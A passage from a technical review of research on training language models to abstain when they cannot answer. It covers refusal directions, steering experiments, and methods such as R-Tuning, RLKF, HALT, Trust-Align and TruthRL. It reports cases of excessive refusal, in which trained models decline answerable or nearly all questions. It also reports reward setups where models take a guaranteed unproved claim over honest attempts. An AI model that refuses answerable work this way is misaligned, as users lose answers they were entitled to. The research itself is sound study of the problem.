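| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Invented entity | 0.19 |
| Son and colleagues | Six models | Fictional or unsupported subject | 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree most |

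The choice of layer does not explain the gap, because Aaliyan's highest value at any layer is only 0.18. The choice of prompts may explain more. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined the prompts they should have declined and answered the controls. Their directions therefore include whatever happens inside a model just before it declines, such as making "sorry" a likely first word. Du and Hu's models almost never refused outright, so their direction reflects recognition of a problem without a refusal.

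This cannot be the whole explanation, because Aaliyan's model abstained on most questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. Son and colleagues' knowledge prompts may also have partly triggered safety refusals. The prompts' topics include access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse, and a model asked for a fictional person's phone number might decline on privacy grounds. The method of calculation also affects the result. Du and Hu's average cosine was 0.24 when they used the whole hidden state and fell to 0.09 when they excluded the variation found among ordinary answerable problems, such as in topic and format.

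The different kinds of abstention probably share the mechanism that produces a refusal, but not all the information that leads to one. Son and colleagues' other results support this. The component their two directions share favours general refusal words. The directions differ mainly in the last layers, and the differences concern either the availability of information or law and privacy. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The researchers infer that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason. If so, the reason it gives may not be what caused the refusal.

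A low cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of abstention also doesn't guarantee that one can change without the other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing harmless ones.

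### Whether the information controls the reply

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed a mechanism for how knowledge affects abstention. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, the model declines by default. When the prompt contains a familiar name, features that respond to known entities suppress this default and the model answers. A hallucination can occur when these features suppress the default by mistake. On this account, a model might recognise Kalai's name from his papers, switch off its default refusal, and then produce a birthday it never learned.

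Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found some features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to entities the model knows and others that respond to entities it does not. They used a sparse autoencoder from the published Gemma Scope collection, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with these features could make the model decline questions about entities it knew or invent facts about ones it did not. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

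These features are relevant because the labels used to find them came from the model's own performance. An entity counted as known if the base model answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it answered every question about it wrongly. If these features controlled abstention in ordinary use, the model would already come close to abstaining only when it cannot answer.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this and found that they contribute little. Strong steering can push a feature well beyond any value it takes on ordinary prompts, and may therefore cause behaviour that the feature does not normally cause. Che and Li instead took a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity and copied it into a matched question about a known one. Their measure is

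$$\rho=\frac{\text{rise in abstention after copying the value}}{\text{normal difference in abstention between the two kinds of question}}.$$

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 80% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the first rate to 17%, then $\rho$ is 7/70, or 0.1, and the feature on its own accounts for a tenth of the difference. Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-entity feature, but copying ordinary values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate direction for refusing instructions, so the small transfer was not simply due to an insensitive test.

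They also tested difference-in-means directions for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect, but replacing it with the "known" value did little to stop the model abstaining. The pattern was reversed in Gemma. The Llama result can occur if several parts of the model carry the same information, so that changing one leaves the others in place. This redundancy might also explain why removing Aaliyan's knowledge direction had little effect in the same model.

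Other experiments show that a direction that helps detect a problem can be a poor one for steering the model's replies. When Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B along the difference-in-means direction that perfectly separated real from invented entities, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Steering along a direction that contrasts cautious and confident opening words reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Tilting this second direction slightly towards one that favours refusal words worked better. With that change, the model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones on a separate test, but only 1.8% of questions about real things.

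Du and Hu had more success with impossible problems. Steering Mistral-7B along the direction that identifies these problems changed how often it called a problem invalid by 33 to 44 percentage points more than steering along random directions did. Steering could raise or lower this rate on both mathematics and code, although results for three other models were less consistent. The effect was much weaker on factual questions whose answers were missing from an accompanying passage. Du and Hu conclude that models recognise impossible problems but that their replies do not reliably reflect this. The steering results show that this recognition can affect the reply, but they do not measure how much it normally does.

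Steering a model toward refusal may change only the opening words of its reply. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B so that most of its false answers began like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing the hidden state, worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The steering direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins rather than what the model knows.

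### Training one kind of abstention without changing another

Models have some of the information they need to abstain correctly before they learn to follow instructions. In six base models, Du and Hu's method separated impossible problems from sound ones about 98% of the time. The angle between the direction that encodes this information and the safety direction also changed little between the base and chat versions. For impossible problems, then, a model mostly has to learn to use information it already has when it replies, and ordinary training apparently teaches this poorly. Du and Hu suggest that developers may need to train on such problems directly.

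Training a model to abstain is riskier if abstention and safety refusals share a mechanism. If rewarding "I don't know" makes refusals more likely in general, the model may also decline more harmless requests that look sensitive. Training it to abstain less could have the opposite effect, and Itai and colleagues warn that steering against excessive abstention could weaken safety refusals. Aaliyan's result is more reassuring, but he changed the safety direction in a model that was already trained. Training adjusts many weights at once, and the angle between two directions does not show how both will change.

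The closest evidence about training comes from Son and colleagues, who taught models both kinds of refusal in different orders. Teaching knowledge refusals before safety refusals preserved general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. Training a model in one kind of refusal can therefore affect how it handles other requests. They propose separate training objectives for refusal in general and for judging what the model can answer, but did not test them. A developer who rewards abstention on hard factual questions would be wise to include harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them in training, and to measure refusals of both afterwards.

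These comparisons contrast missing knowledge with danger, ambiguity or impossibility, so they don't directly address Ling and colleagues' distinction, in which compliant abstention occurs on questions the model could have answered. A direct test would take questions on which a model chose "Unknown" and divide them by whether it answers correctly when that option is removed. If a probe could separate the two groups better than a classifier given only the prompt, the model would contain information that a reward could teach it to use. If the probe could not, a reward might still teach the model to abstain less often, but teaching it which of those questions to answer would be difficult.

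## Training on a record of what the model gets right

A developer can find out which questions a model can answer by asking it each one several times and checking the replies, without examining its hidden states. The developer then uses the results as labels to train the model to answer the questions it usually gets right and decline the rest.

### From sampled answers to labels

In its simplest form, the procedure has five steps:

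1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words and no option to abstain.
3. Check the answers, and take the share that are correct as an estimate of forced accuracy, $p$.
4. Choose a cut-off. Pair every question above it with the correct answer and every other question with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

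Suppose a developer takes ten samples per question and sets the cut-off at 0.5:

| Question | Correct answers out of 10 | Reply used in training |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Mauritania? | 9 | "Nouakchott" |
| In what year did Mauritania join the Arab League? | 4 | "I don't know" |
| What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | 0 | "I don't know" |

The cut-off should equal the threshold $t$ that suits the model's use. A cut-off of 0.5 is right when a wrong answer loses one point. If a wrong answer loses only a third of a point, the cut-off should be 0.25, and the model should learn to answer the Arab League question.

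Ten samples can also put a question on the wrong side of the cut-off. If every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand, a question with four correct answers out of ten still has a 27% chance of a true $p$ above 0.5. With 40 correct out of 100, the chance falls to about 2%, but this takes ten times as many samples. The added accuracy may not be worth the extra sampling, because most mistakes occur close to the cut-off, where they do little harm. When a wrong answer loses one point, declining a question with $p=0.6$ gives up only 0.2 points on average. A question with $p=0.9$ would get four or fewer correct answers out of ten only about once in 7,000 times.

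### R-Tuning and knowledge feedback

In *R-Tuning*, an early version of this method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer each training question only once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The model therefore also trained on facts it did not know, which Schulman blamed for hallucination, but it learned to mark them as unreliable.

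One attempt is a crude test of a single question. If $p$ is 0.4, the question has a 40% chance of the label "I am sure". These errors average out over many similar questions, and a model that generalises across such questions should learn to output "I am sure" about 40% of the time, which matches its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested three LLaMA-type models by ranking each model's answers from most to least confident and scoring how well this ranking put correct answers first. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The differences were mostly small for the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter model gained 10 to 17 points in three of its four tests. The score also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge.

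Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF), which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, introduced, turns the record into preference data. A program samples several answers from the model, counts the correct ones and builds a pair by a fixed rule:

| Sampled answers that are correct | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| All | A correct answer | A refusal |
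| Some | A correct answer | A wrong answer |
| None | A refusal | A wrong answer |

The researchers trained a reward model first on ordinary helpfulness data and then on these pairs. They used reinforcement learning with this reward model to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat.

Without a system prompt, the original model answered 36.1% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly and 59.4% wrongly, and refused 4.5%. After RLKF, it answered 31.9% correctly and 11.9% wrongly, and refused 56.2%. Refusals rose by 51.7 percentage points while correct answers fell by only 4.2, so about 8% of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. If the model had chosen which additional questions to refuse at random, about 38% of the extra refusals would have replaced a correct answer, because that was its original accuracy on the questions it answered.

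The same calculation for the other tests measures how well the new refusals matched the questions the model could not answer, assuming its remaining answers stayed the same. The baseline is Llama 2's default system prompt, which makes the model more cautious without any training.

| Test | Initial accuracy when answering | Extra refusals that replaced correct answers, cautious prompt | Extra refusals that replaced correct answers, RLKF |
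|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 38% | 30% | 8% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60% | 87% | 30% |

The cautious prompt made the model refuse questions almost regardless of whether it could answer them. Its result on TriviaQA is so poor that the prompt probably also changed some of the answers. With RLKF, the model refused selectively on arithmetic and fairly selectively on TriviaQA, but only slightly better than chance on GSM8K, where Xu and colleagues built the pairs without using the correct answers.

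### HALT

When a long answer is right in some parts and wrong in others, a single label for the whole question discards correct material or keeps errors. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) labels fragments of an answer instead, as Becker and colleagues did with the claims in their biographies.

For each prompt, the pretrained model writes five responses, guided by four worked examples. Software splits each response into fragments. A fragment is a single fact in a biography, a step in a mathematical solution, a sentence in a medical answer or a line in a program. Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, checks the fragments against a reference solution or, for biographies, the person's Wikipedia article.

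The facts in a biography are mostly independent, so HALT deletes only the wrong ones. A step in a solution depends on the steps before it, so HALT cuts the response at the first error and adds "Unsure from here". The model then trains on what is left of its own responses.

A developer sets the level of caution by choosing which of the five responses to use. Using the best response makes the model answer more freely, and using the third best makes it more cautious. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the problem is to find what fraction of a rectangle is filled by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious training reply gives the triangle's area and then ends with "Unsure from here". The intermediate one also includes the rectangle's area, and the least cautious one reaches the answer of one half.

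They fine-tuned four models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. Correctness is the share of a response's fragments that are right, and completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number that a full answer needs. HALT raised correctness by 15% on average, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, was 4% higher than that of the baseline methods.

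The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 70B when completeness counts only the fragments the pretrained model could get right. A perfect score would mean the model gave all of those fragments and nothing else.

| Training method | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Answer in full or abstain entirely | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
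| HALT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Training on labels for whole questions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four subjects, perhaps because it discarded the correct beginnings of solutions. HALT's advantage shrinks when completeness is measured against everything a full answer needs. By this measure, Llama 3 70B scored 0.68 in mathematics with either HALT or ordinary fine-tuning, and HALT did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in programming.

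The headline result comes from one Llama 3 70B model trained on all four subjects at the most cautious setting. Its correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its completeness was only 25%. According to the abstract, this is 53% of the completeness after ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that ordinary fine-tuning reached about 47%.

Based on these averages, where full answers need 100 fragments, the ordinary model supplies roughly 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones, and the HALT model roughly 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT loses 22 right fragments but avoids 41 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong fragment does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, a condition that seems easy to meet in medical advice. For a user who can easily check the output, the fuller answer may be better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a version for such users,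 which includes the doubtful fragments but marks them as uncertain.

The evaluator that produced the labels was fairly accurate on prose but less accurate on code. Compared with human labels, it misjudged an average of 0.27 out of about 10 facts in a biography and 1.14 out of about 8 lines in a program.

### How each method treats a question with forced accuracy of 0.4

Each method has a cut-off, but it is explicit only in the simplest procedure. For a short question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the rules work out as follows:

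| Method | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Ten samples, cut-off of 0.5 | The answer with a probability of 17%, otherwise "I don't know" |
| R-Tuning | "I am sure" with a probability of 40%, otherwise "I am unsure" |
| RLKF with ten samples | Almost always a correct answer preferred to a wrong one, with no refusal |
| HALT, best of five responses | The answer with a probability of 92% |
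| HALT, third best of five responses | The answer with a probability of 32% |

Of the methods in this section, RLKF does the least to set when a model starts refusing. Its pairs compare refusals with answers only on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so they do not determine how often the model must fail on a question before it should refuse. A developer who needs a particular threshold would have to add pairs for questions the model sometimes gets right.

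### Why nobody needs to see the cause

RLKF's program is no better than Ling and colleagues' annotators at telling capability-bounded abstention from compliant abstention by reading a refusal, but it doesn't need to, because it ranks the refusal according to how the model did when it answered the same question. If the model always gets the question right, the program ranks a correct answer above the refusal, whatever led the model to refuse.

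When the model's samples contained no refusal, Xu and colleagues used one of 50 refusals written by ChatGPT in the pair. Nothing inside the trained model caused these refusals, so there was no internal cause for an annotator to miss, but the model still learned from the pairs to refuse selectively.

The preference pairs must come from the model being trained, which rules out most public preference data, as Xu and colleagues point out. A judge that only compares whole replies is not an adequate substitute for a record of what the model gets right. When a language model compared Llama 3 70B with and without HALT, it favoured the HALT version in 66% of the comparisons where it picked a winner on biographies, but in only 45% on mathematics and 42% on programming. Training on those choices would discourage partial answers in mathematics and programming, even where the missing steps would have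 been wrong.

To remove Abstention Inflation as well, the developer should give each question the same label whether or not it includes an "Unknown" option. HALT's biography prompts included an instruction to write "Unsure from here" if the model was unsure how to continue, so its results do not show how the model would behave without that instruction.

### Problems with the labels

The labels describe the model before training, and training can change what it knows. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the questions it already answered most accurately and confidently. The model's accuracy rose on 69% of the questions from the MMLU knowledge test where it had been below 0.5. An "I don't know" label on such a question may be wrong by the end of training, and according to the paper, this mismatch is a significant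 cause of excessive refusal.

The 69% figure probably overstates the problem. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 would not change the label at a cut-off of 0.5, and questions selected for a low score tend to do better on a second measurement by chance alone. But training can change accuracy a lot. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the preferred replies from their arithmetic pairs, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 52.4%. A developer can sample the model again and relabel the questions after each round of training, although this takes more computation. A new model also needs new labels.

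Most of these methods need correct answers, which are not available for many of the questions people ask. Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute that measures how much the model's answers vary. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed

$$u=-\sum_j f_j \ln f_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. Ten identical answers give $u=0$, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest $u$ received the label "I am unsure". This generally worked better than checking a single answer, but it has two weaknesses. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times counts as certain, and half the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows.

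For GSM8K, RLKF also relied on agreement between samples, ranking an answer above a refusal if more than half of the samples agreed. The resulting labels were noisy. A reward model trained on these pairs and the ordinary helpfulness data picked the better reply in only 53% of GSM8K test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the arithmetic pairs, which were labelled using correct answers, raised this to 67%. Having some checked answers in one subject may therefore help in another where none are available.

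A model can also fit the labels by learning which topics are hard, without learning to judge individual questions. After RLKF, Llama 2 refused fewer additions and subtractions and more multiplications and divisions. The model could have learned this sensible behaviour from the arithmetic symbols. Such a rule fails on an easy question that looks hard, or on a new subject where the symbols mean something else.

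Fine-tuning on one subject can make a model far more reluctant to answer questions in another without making it better at choosing which ones to answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama 2 on arithmetic pairs, without reinforcement learning. It refused about 80% of GSM8K questions and got 23% of the rest right, compared with 25% for the original model without a system prompt. RLKF did better, but its training included GSM8K questions, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning transfers better to a new subject.

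Training on several subjects may help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on five datasets at once also ranked their answers on a sixth dataset better than ordinary models did. A stricter test would compare questions with the same topic and similar wording that differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

### Labels based on documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Questions can then also be labeled by whether the passages contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) presents Trust-Align, which uses preference training to make a model answer only from the retrieved passages and abstain when they don't contain the answer. This is useful when every answer must have a source, but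 the label doesn't measure what the model can answer on its own.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Trust-Align on questions about the video game Minecraft. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions and 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, such as the protection given by copper horse armour. Models received five passages from an older version of the wiki and could also use their own knowledge. The table compares two Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from.

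| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Trust-Align 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on all answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions attempted | 50.3% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |

Trust-Align made both models much better at declining unanswerable questions, but it more than halved their accuracy on answerable ones. The 3B version declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its baseline scored 43.2% on those 395, which implies about 57% on the 305 that Trust-Align attempted. If abstention had been unrelated to whether the baseline answered correctly, both figures would have been about 49%. If Trust-Align had attempted only questions that the baseline got right, they would have been roughly 10% and 100%. The Trust-Align model therefore had only a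 slight tendency to decline the questions its baseline got wrong.

Trust-Align's accuracy on attempted questions supports the same conclusion. A model that declines more than half of the questions should be much more accurate on the rest if it attempts the ones it can answer. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, barely above the 50.3% its baseline scored while attempting nearly all of them, and Trust-Align 7B scored slightly below its baseline.

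The document rule explains only a small part of this. The search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so it was missing for about 63 of the 700. At least 332 of the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined therefore came with the relevant passage. The model may have failed to recognise answers in an unfamiliar kind of text, or learned a general reluctance to answer. Thakur and colleagues note that Trust-Align was built for a different setting, so the result is evidence about how its abstention transfers, not about how well it does its original task. Abstain-R1, which they also tested, lost less accuracy.

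Even a model that followed the document rule exactly would sometimes withhold answers it knows. For a system that may use its own knowledge, a better label is whether the model answers the question correctly when given the passages. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does this with in-context fine-tuning, in which the training prompts include passages. The target reply is the correct answer if the model and the passages together can supply it, and a refusal if they can't. Because the labels depend on both the model and the documents, a developer has to measure them again when either changes.

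## Rewarding correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently

Labels made before training go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes new replies at every step and a program scores each one. But the usual accuracy reward teaches the model to guess. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, and the program can still compute it from the stored answer alone.

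Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer when its forced accuracy, $p$, is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The table gives this threshold for six penalties, along with the average reward for answering a question that the model gets right 80% of the time.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Average reward for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.2 |
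| 10 | 0.91 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −3.2 |

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with each of these penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They also tried stating the penalty in the prompt without this training. Eleven frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given mathematical, medical and science questions and told that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

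### How group-based training uses the reward

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program gives each reply $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each $r_i$. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
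4. The algorithm makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of the change and usually charges the model for drifting from its starting point.

Suppose λ is 1 and the model abstains in two of its eight replies to each of two questions. Without the division, the advantages are:

| Question | Other six replies | Average reward | Advantage of each answer | Advantage of each abstention |
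|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai's birthday | Wrong dates | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Capital of Mauritania | "Nouakchott" | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The same abstention becomes more likely on the birthday question and less likely on the capital question. With an accuracy reward, all eight replies to the birthday question would score the same, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. It would still learn not to abstain on the capital question, so training could make abstention less likely but never more likely.

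*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in the training of Llama 3.1 8B. An accuracy reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. With a three-way reward and λ = 1, abstention became more common in groups that otherwise contained only wrong answers, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average effect of a group when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. If the model answers a question with probability $a$, the push on its log-odds of answering is proportional to

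$$a(1-a)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda\big].$$

The bracket is the average reward for answering, so training on each question moves the model toward the choice that is optimal under Chow's rule. The factor $a(1-a)$ reflects how often a group contains both an answer and an abstention. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that has stopped answering a question therefore receives almost no signal to start again, even if it could answer correctly.

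### Whether abstentions replace wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues used easy and hard versions of their logic puzzles. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents.

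Each study included a version of the model trained only for accuracy, which almost never abstained. Comparing this version with the one trained to abstain gives an estimate of how many abstentions replaced correct answers, assuming the other answers stayed the same.

| Test | λ | Correct, accuracy reward | Correct, three-way reward | Abstained | Abstentions that replaced a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
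| Logic puzzles | 1 | 84% | 77.5% | 19.5% | 33% |
| MATH | 1 | 88.6% | 87.6% | 6% | 16% |
| MATH | 10 | 88.6% | 63% | 34% | 75% |
| CRAG with documents | 1 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 24% | 16% |
| CRAG without documents | 1 | 42.8% | 38.7% | 45% | 9% |

If the models had abstained at random, the last column would roughly match the accuracy in the third. It is far lower in every row with λ = 1, so the models abstained mainly on questions they would have got wrong. The 75% for MATH is reasonable because, with a penalty of 10, the model should decline any question it would get right less than 91% of the time. Answering questions with an average accuracy of 75% would have earned an average of −1.75 points each.

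The logic-puzzle model seems to decide whether to abstain based on how well its reasoning went in that attempt, as well as on the puzzle itself. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a puzzle until the model trained with λ = 1 gave an answer, up to 64 times, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 79% of the answers that replaced abstentions were therefore correct, whereas the accuracy-trained model would have solved only a third of those puzzles in one attempt. A reasoning model can thus abstain on a puzzle that it could solve in another attempt.

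TruthRL also did better than the methods that train on a record of what the model gets right. On CRAG with documents, it answered 56.6% of questions correctly and 19.4% wrongly, compared with 49.5% and 30.6% for RLKF and 48.4% and 33.1% for R-Tuning. The comparison with R-Tuning is somewhat uneven, because Wei and colleagues labelled a training question "I don't know" only if the model failed it in all 256 samples. That threshold is close to zero, while TruthRL's is 0.5.

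The two methods differed most on the math word problems in GSM8K, which neither model had been trained on. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. TruthRL did not make the model abstain in a subject it was good at, whereas Trust-Align did so with questions about Minecraft.

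Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The thresholds below follow from these rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 added 9.7 percentage points of abstention and removed 6.1 points of correct answers. About 63% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced a correct answer, as expected if they fell on questions with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.75. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also sets the threshold at 0.5. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, the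 model rewarded for abstaining would have the highest score.

A developer who wants several levels of caution may need to train a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied by question and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

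Abstain-R1 extends verifiable rewards to unanswerable questions by also rewarding a model for saying what is missing. That explanation helps users fix a flawed question, but the method doesn't test whether a model declines well-posed questions that are beyond its ability.

### Penalties that silence a model

A reward with the right optimum can still produce a model that declines everything. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 100 steps with different penalties. Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.701 when it answered. If one treats all the problems as having this accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same when

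$$\lambda^*=\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.701}{0.299}\approx2.34.$$

They chose penalties on both sides of this critical value.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Threshold | Held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | At least 99% in both runs |

With the largest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, since a model that solves a problem with probability $p=0.9$ has a 43% chance of solving it in all eight samples. But a model that abstained according to its ability would have kept answering the problems it almost never got wrong.

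The runs with smaller penalties were not very selective either. Below the critical penalty, the model answered most problems on which its original accuracy was below the threshold. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it was somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. In all these runs, however, the model's average accuracy across problems seems to have mattered more than its accuracy on each one.

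In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model kept answering because its accuracy improved. Answering lost about 0.18 points on average at first, but accuracy passed the break-even level of 0.75 within 40 steps, after which answering gained points on average. With the largest penalty, accuracy rose to 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, short of the 0.90 needed to break even, and answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between two effects. The reward for correct answers makes the model more accurate, but only while it keeps attempting answers, and the penalty makes attempts rarer.

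They tested this explanation on a logic task in which the model could make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a refutation that might earn more. In some runs, a program rewarded only valid refutations. In others, it rewarded refutations at random, at the starting model's success rate, so better refutations earned no more than worse ones. They compared nine matched pairs of runs in which attempts initially earned less than the guaranteed reward. All nine runs with random rewards converged on the guaranteed option, while five of the nine with real checking recovered or remained mostly honest. This supports the idea that getting better at the task can help a run avoid or recover from that outcome, although they did not repeat the random-reward test for abstention.

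The race may also explain why the model in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiments temporarily abstained on nearly all puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise at a penalty of 10 as the model learning where to abstain. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can start answering easy puzzles again only if it improves at them or learns to tell them from hard ones.

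### How hard questions affect easy ones

A model can stop answering questions it gets right, which the formula for a single question doesn't explain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, attribute this to the fact that training a language model on one question also changes its replies to others. They prove that if training could adjust the tendency to answer each question separately, the model would come close to following Chow's rule.

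Suppose a model has a forced accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 points. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question but −3.4 on a hard one. If the model initially raises or lowers its tendency to answer on all questions at once, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and it learns to abstain on everything. Its average reward then rises from about −1.48 to 0. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement, even though answering only the easy questions would earn an average of 0.225.

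Che and colleagues simulated this case. The trained policy answered nothing, even when the model had a strong signal of which questions were easy and the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions.

The charge for drifting from the starting model might be expected to prevent this, but it weakens at the same time as the reward signal. Let $v$ be the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ their starting value and β the weight of the charge. For a single question, the combined push on $v$ is

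$$a(1-a)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The last term pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies it. When the model answers once in a thousand attempts, this factor is about 1/250 of its value when the model answers half the time.

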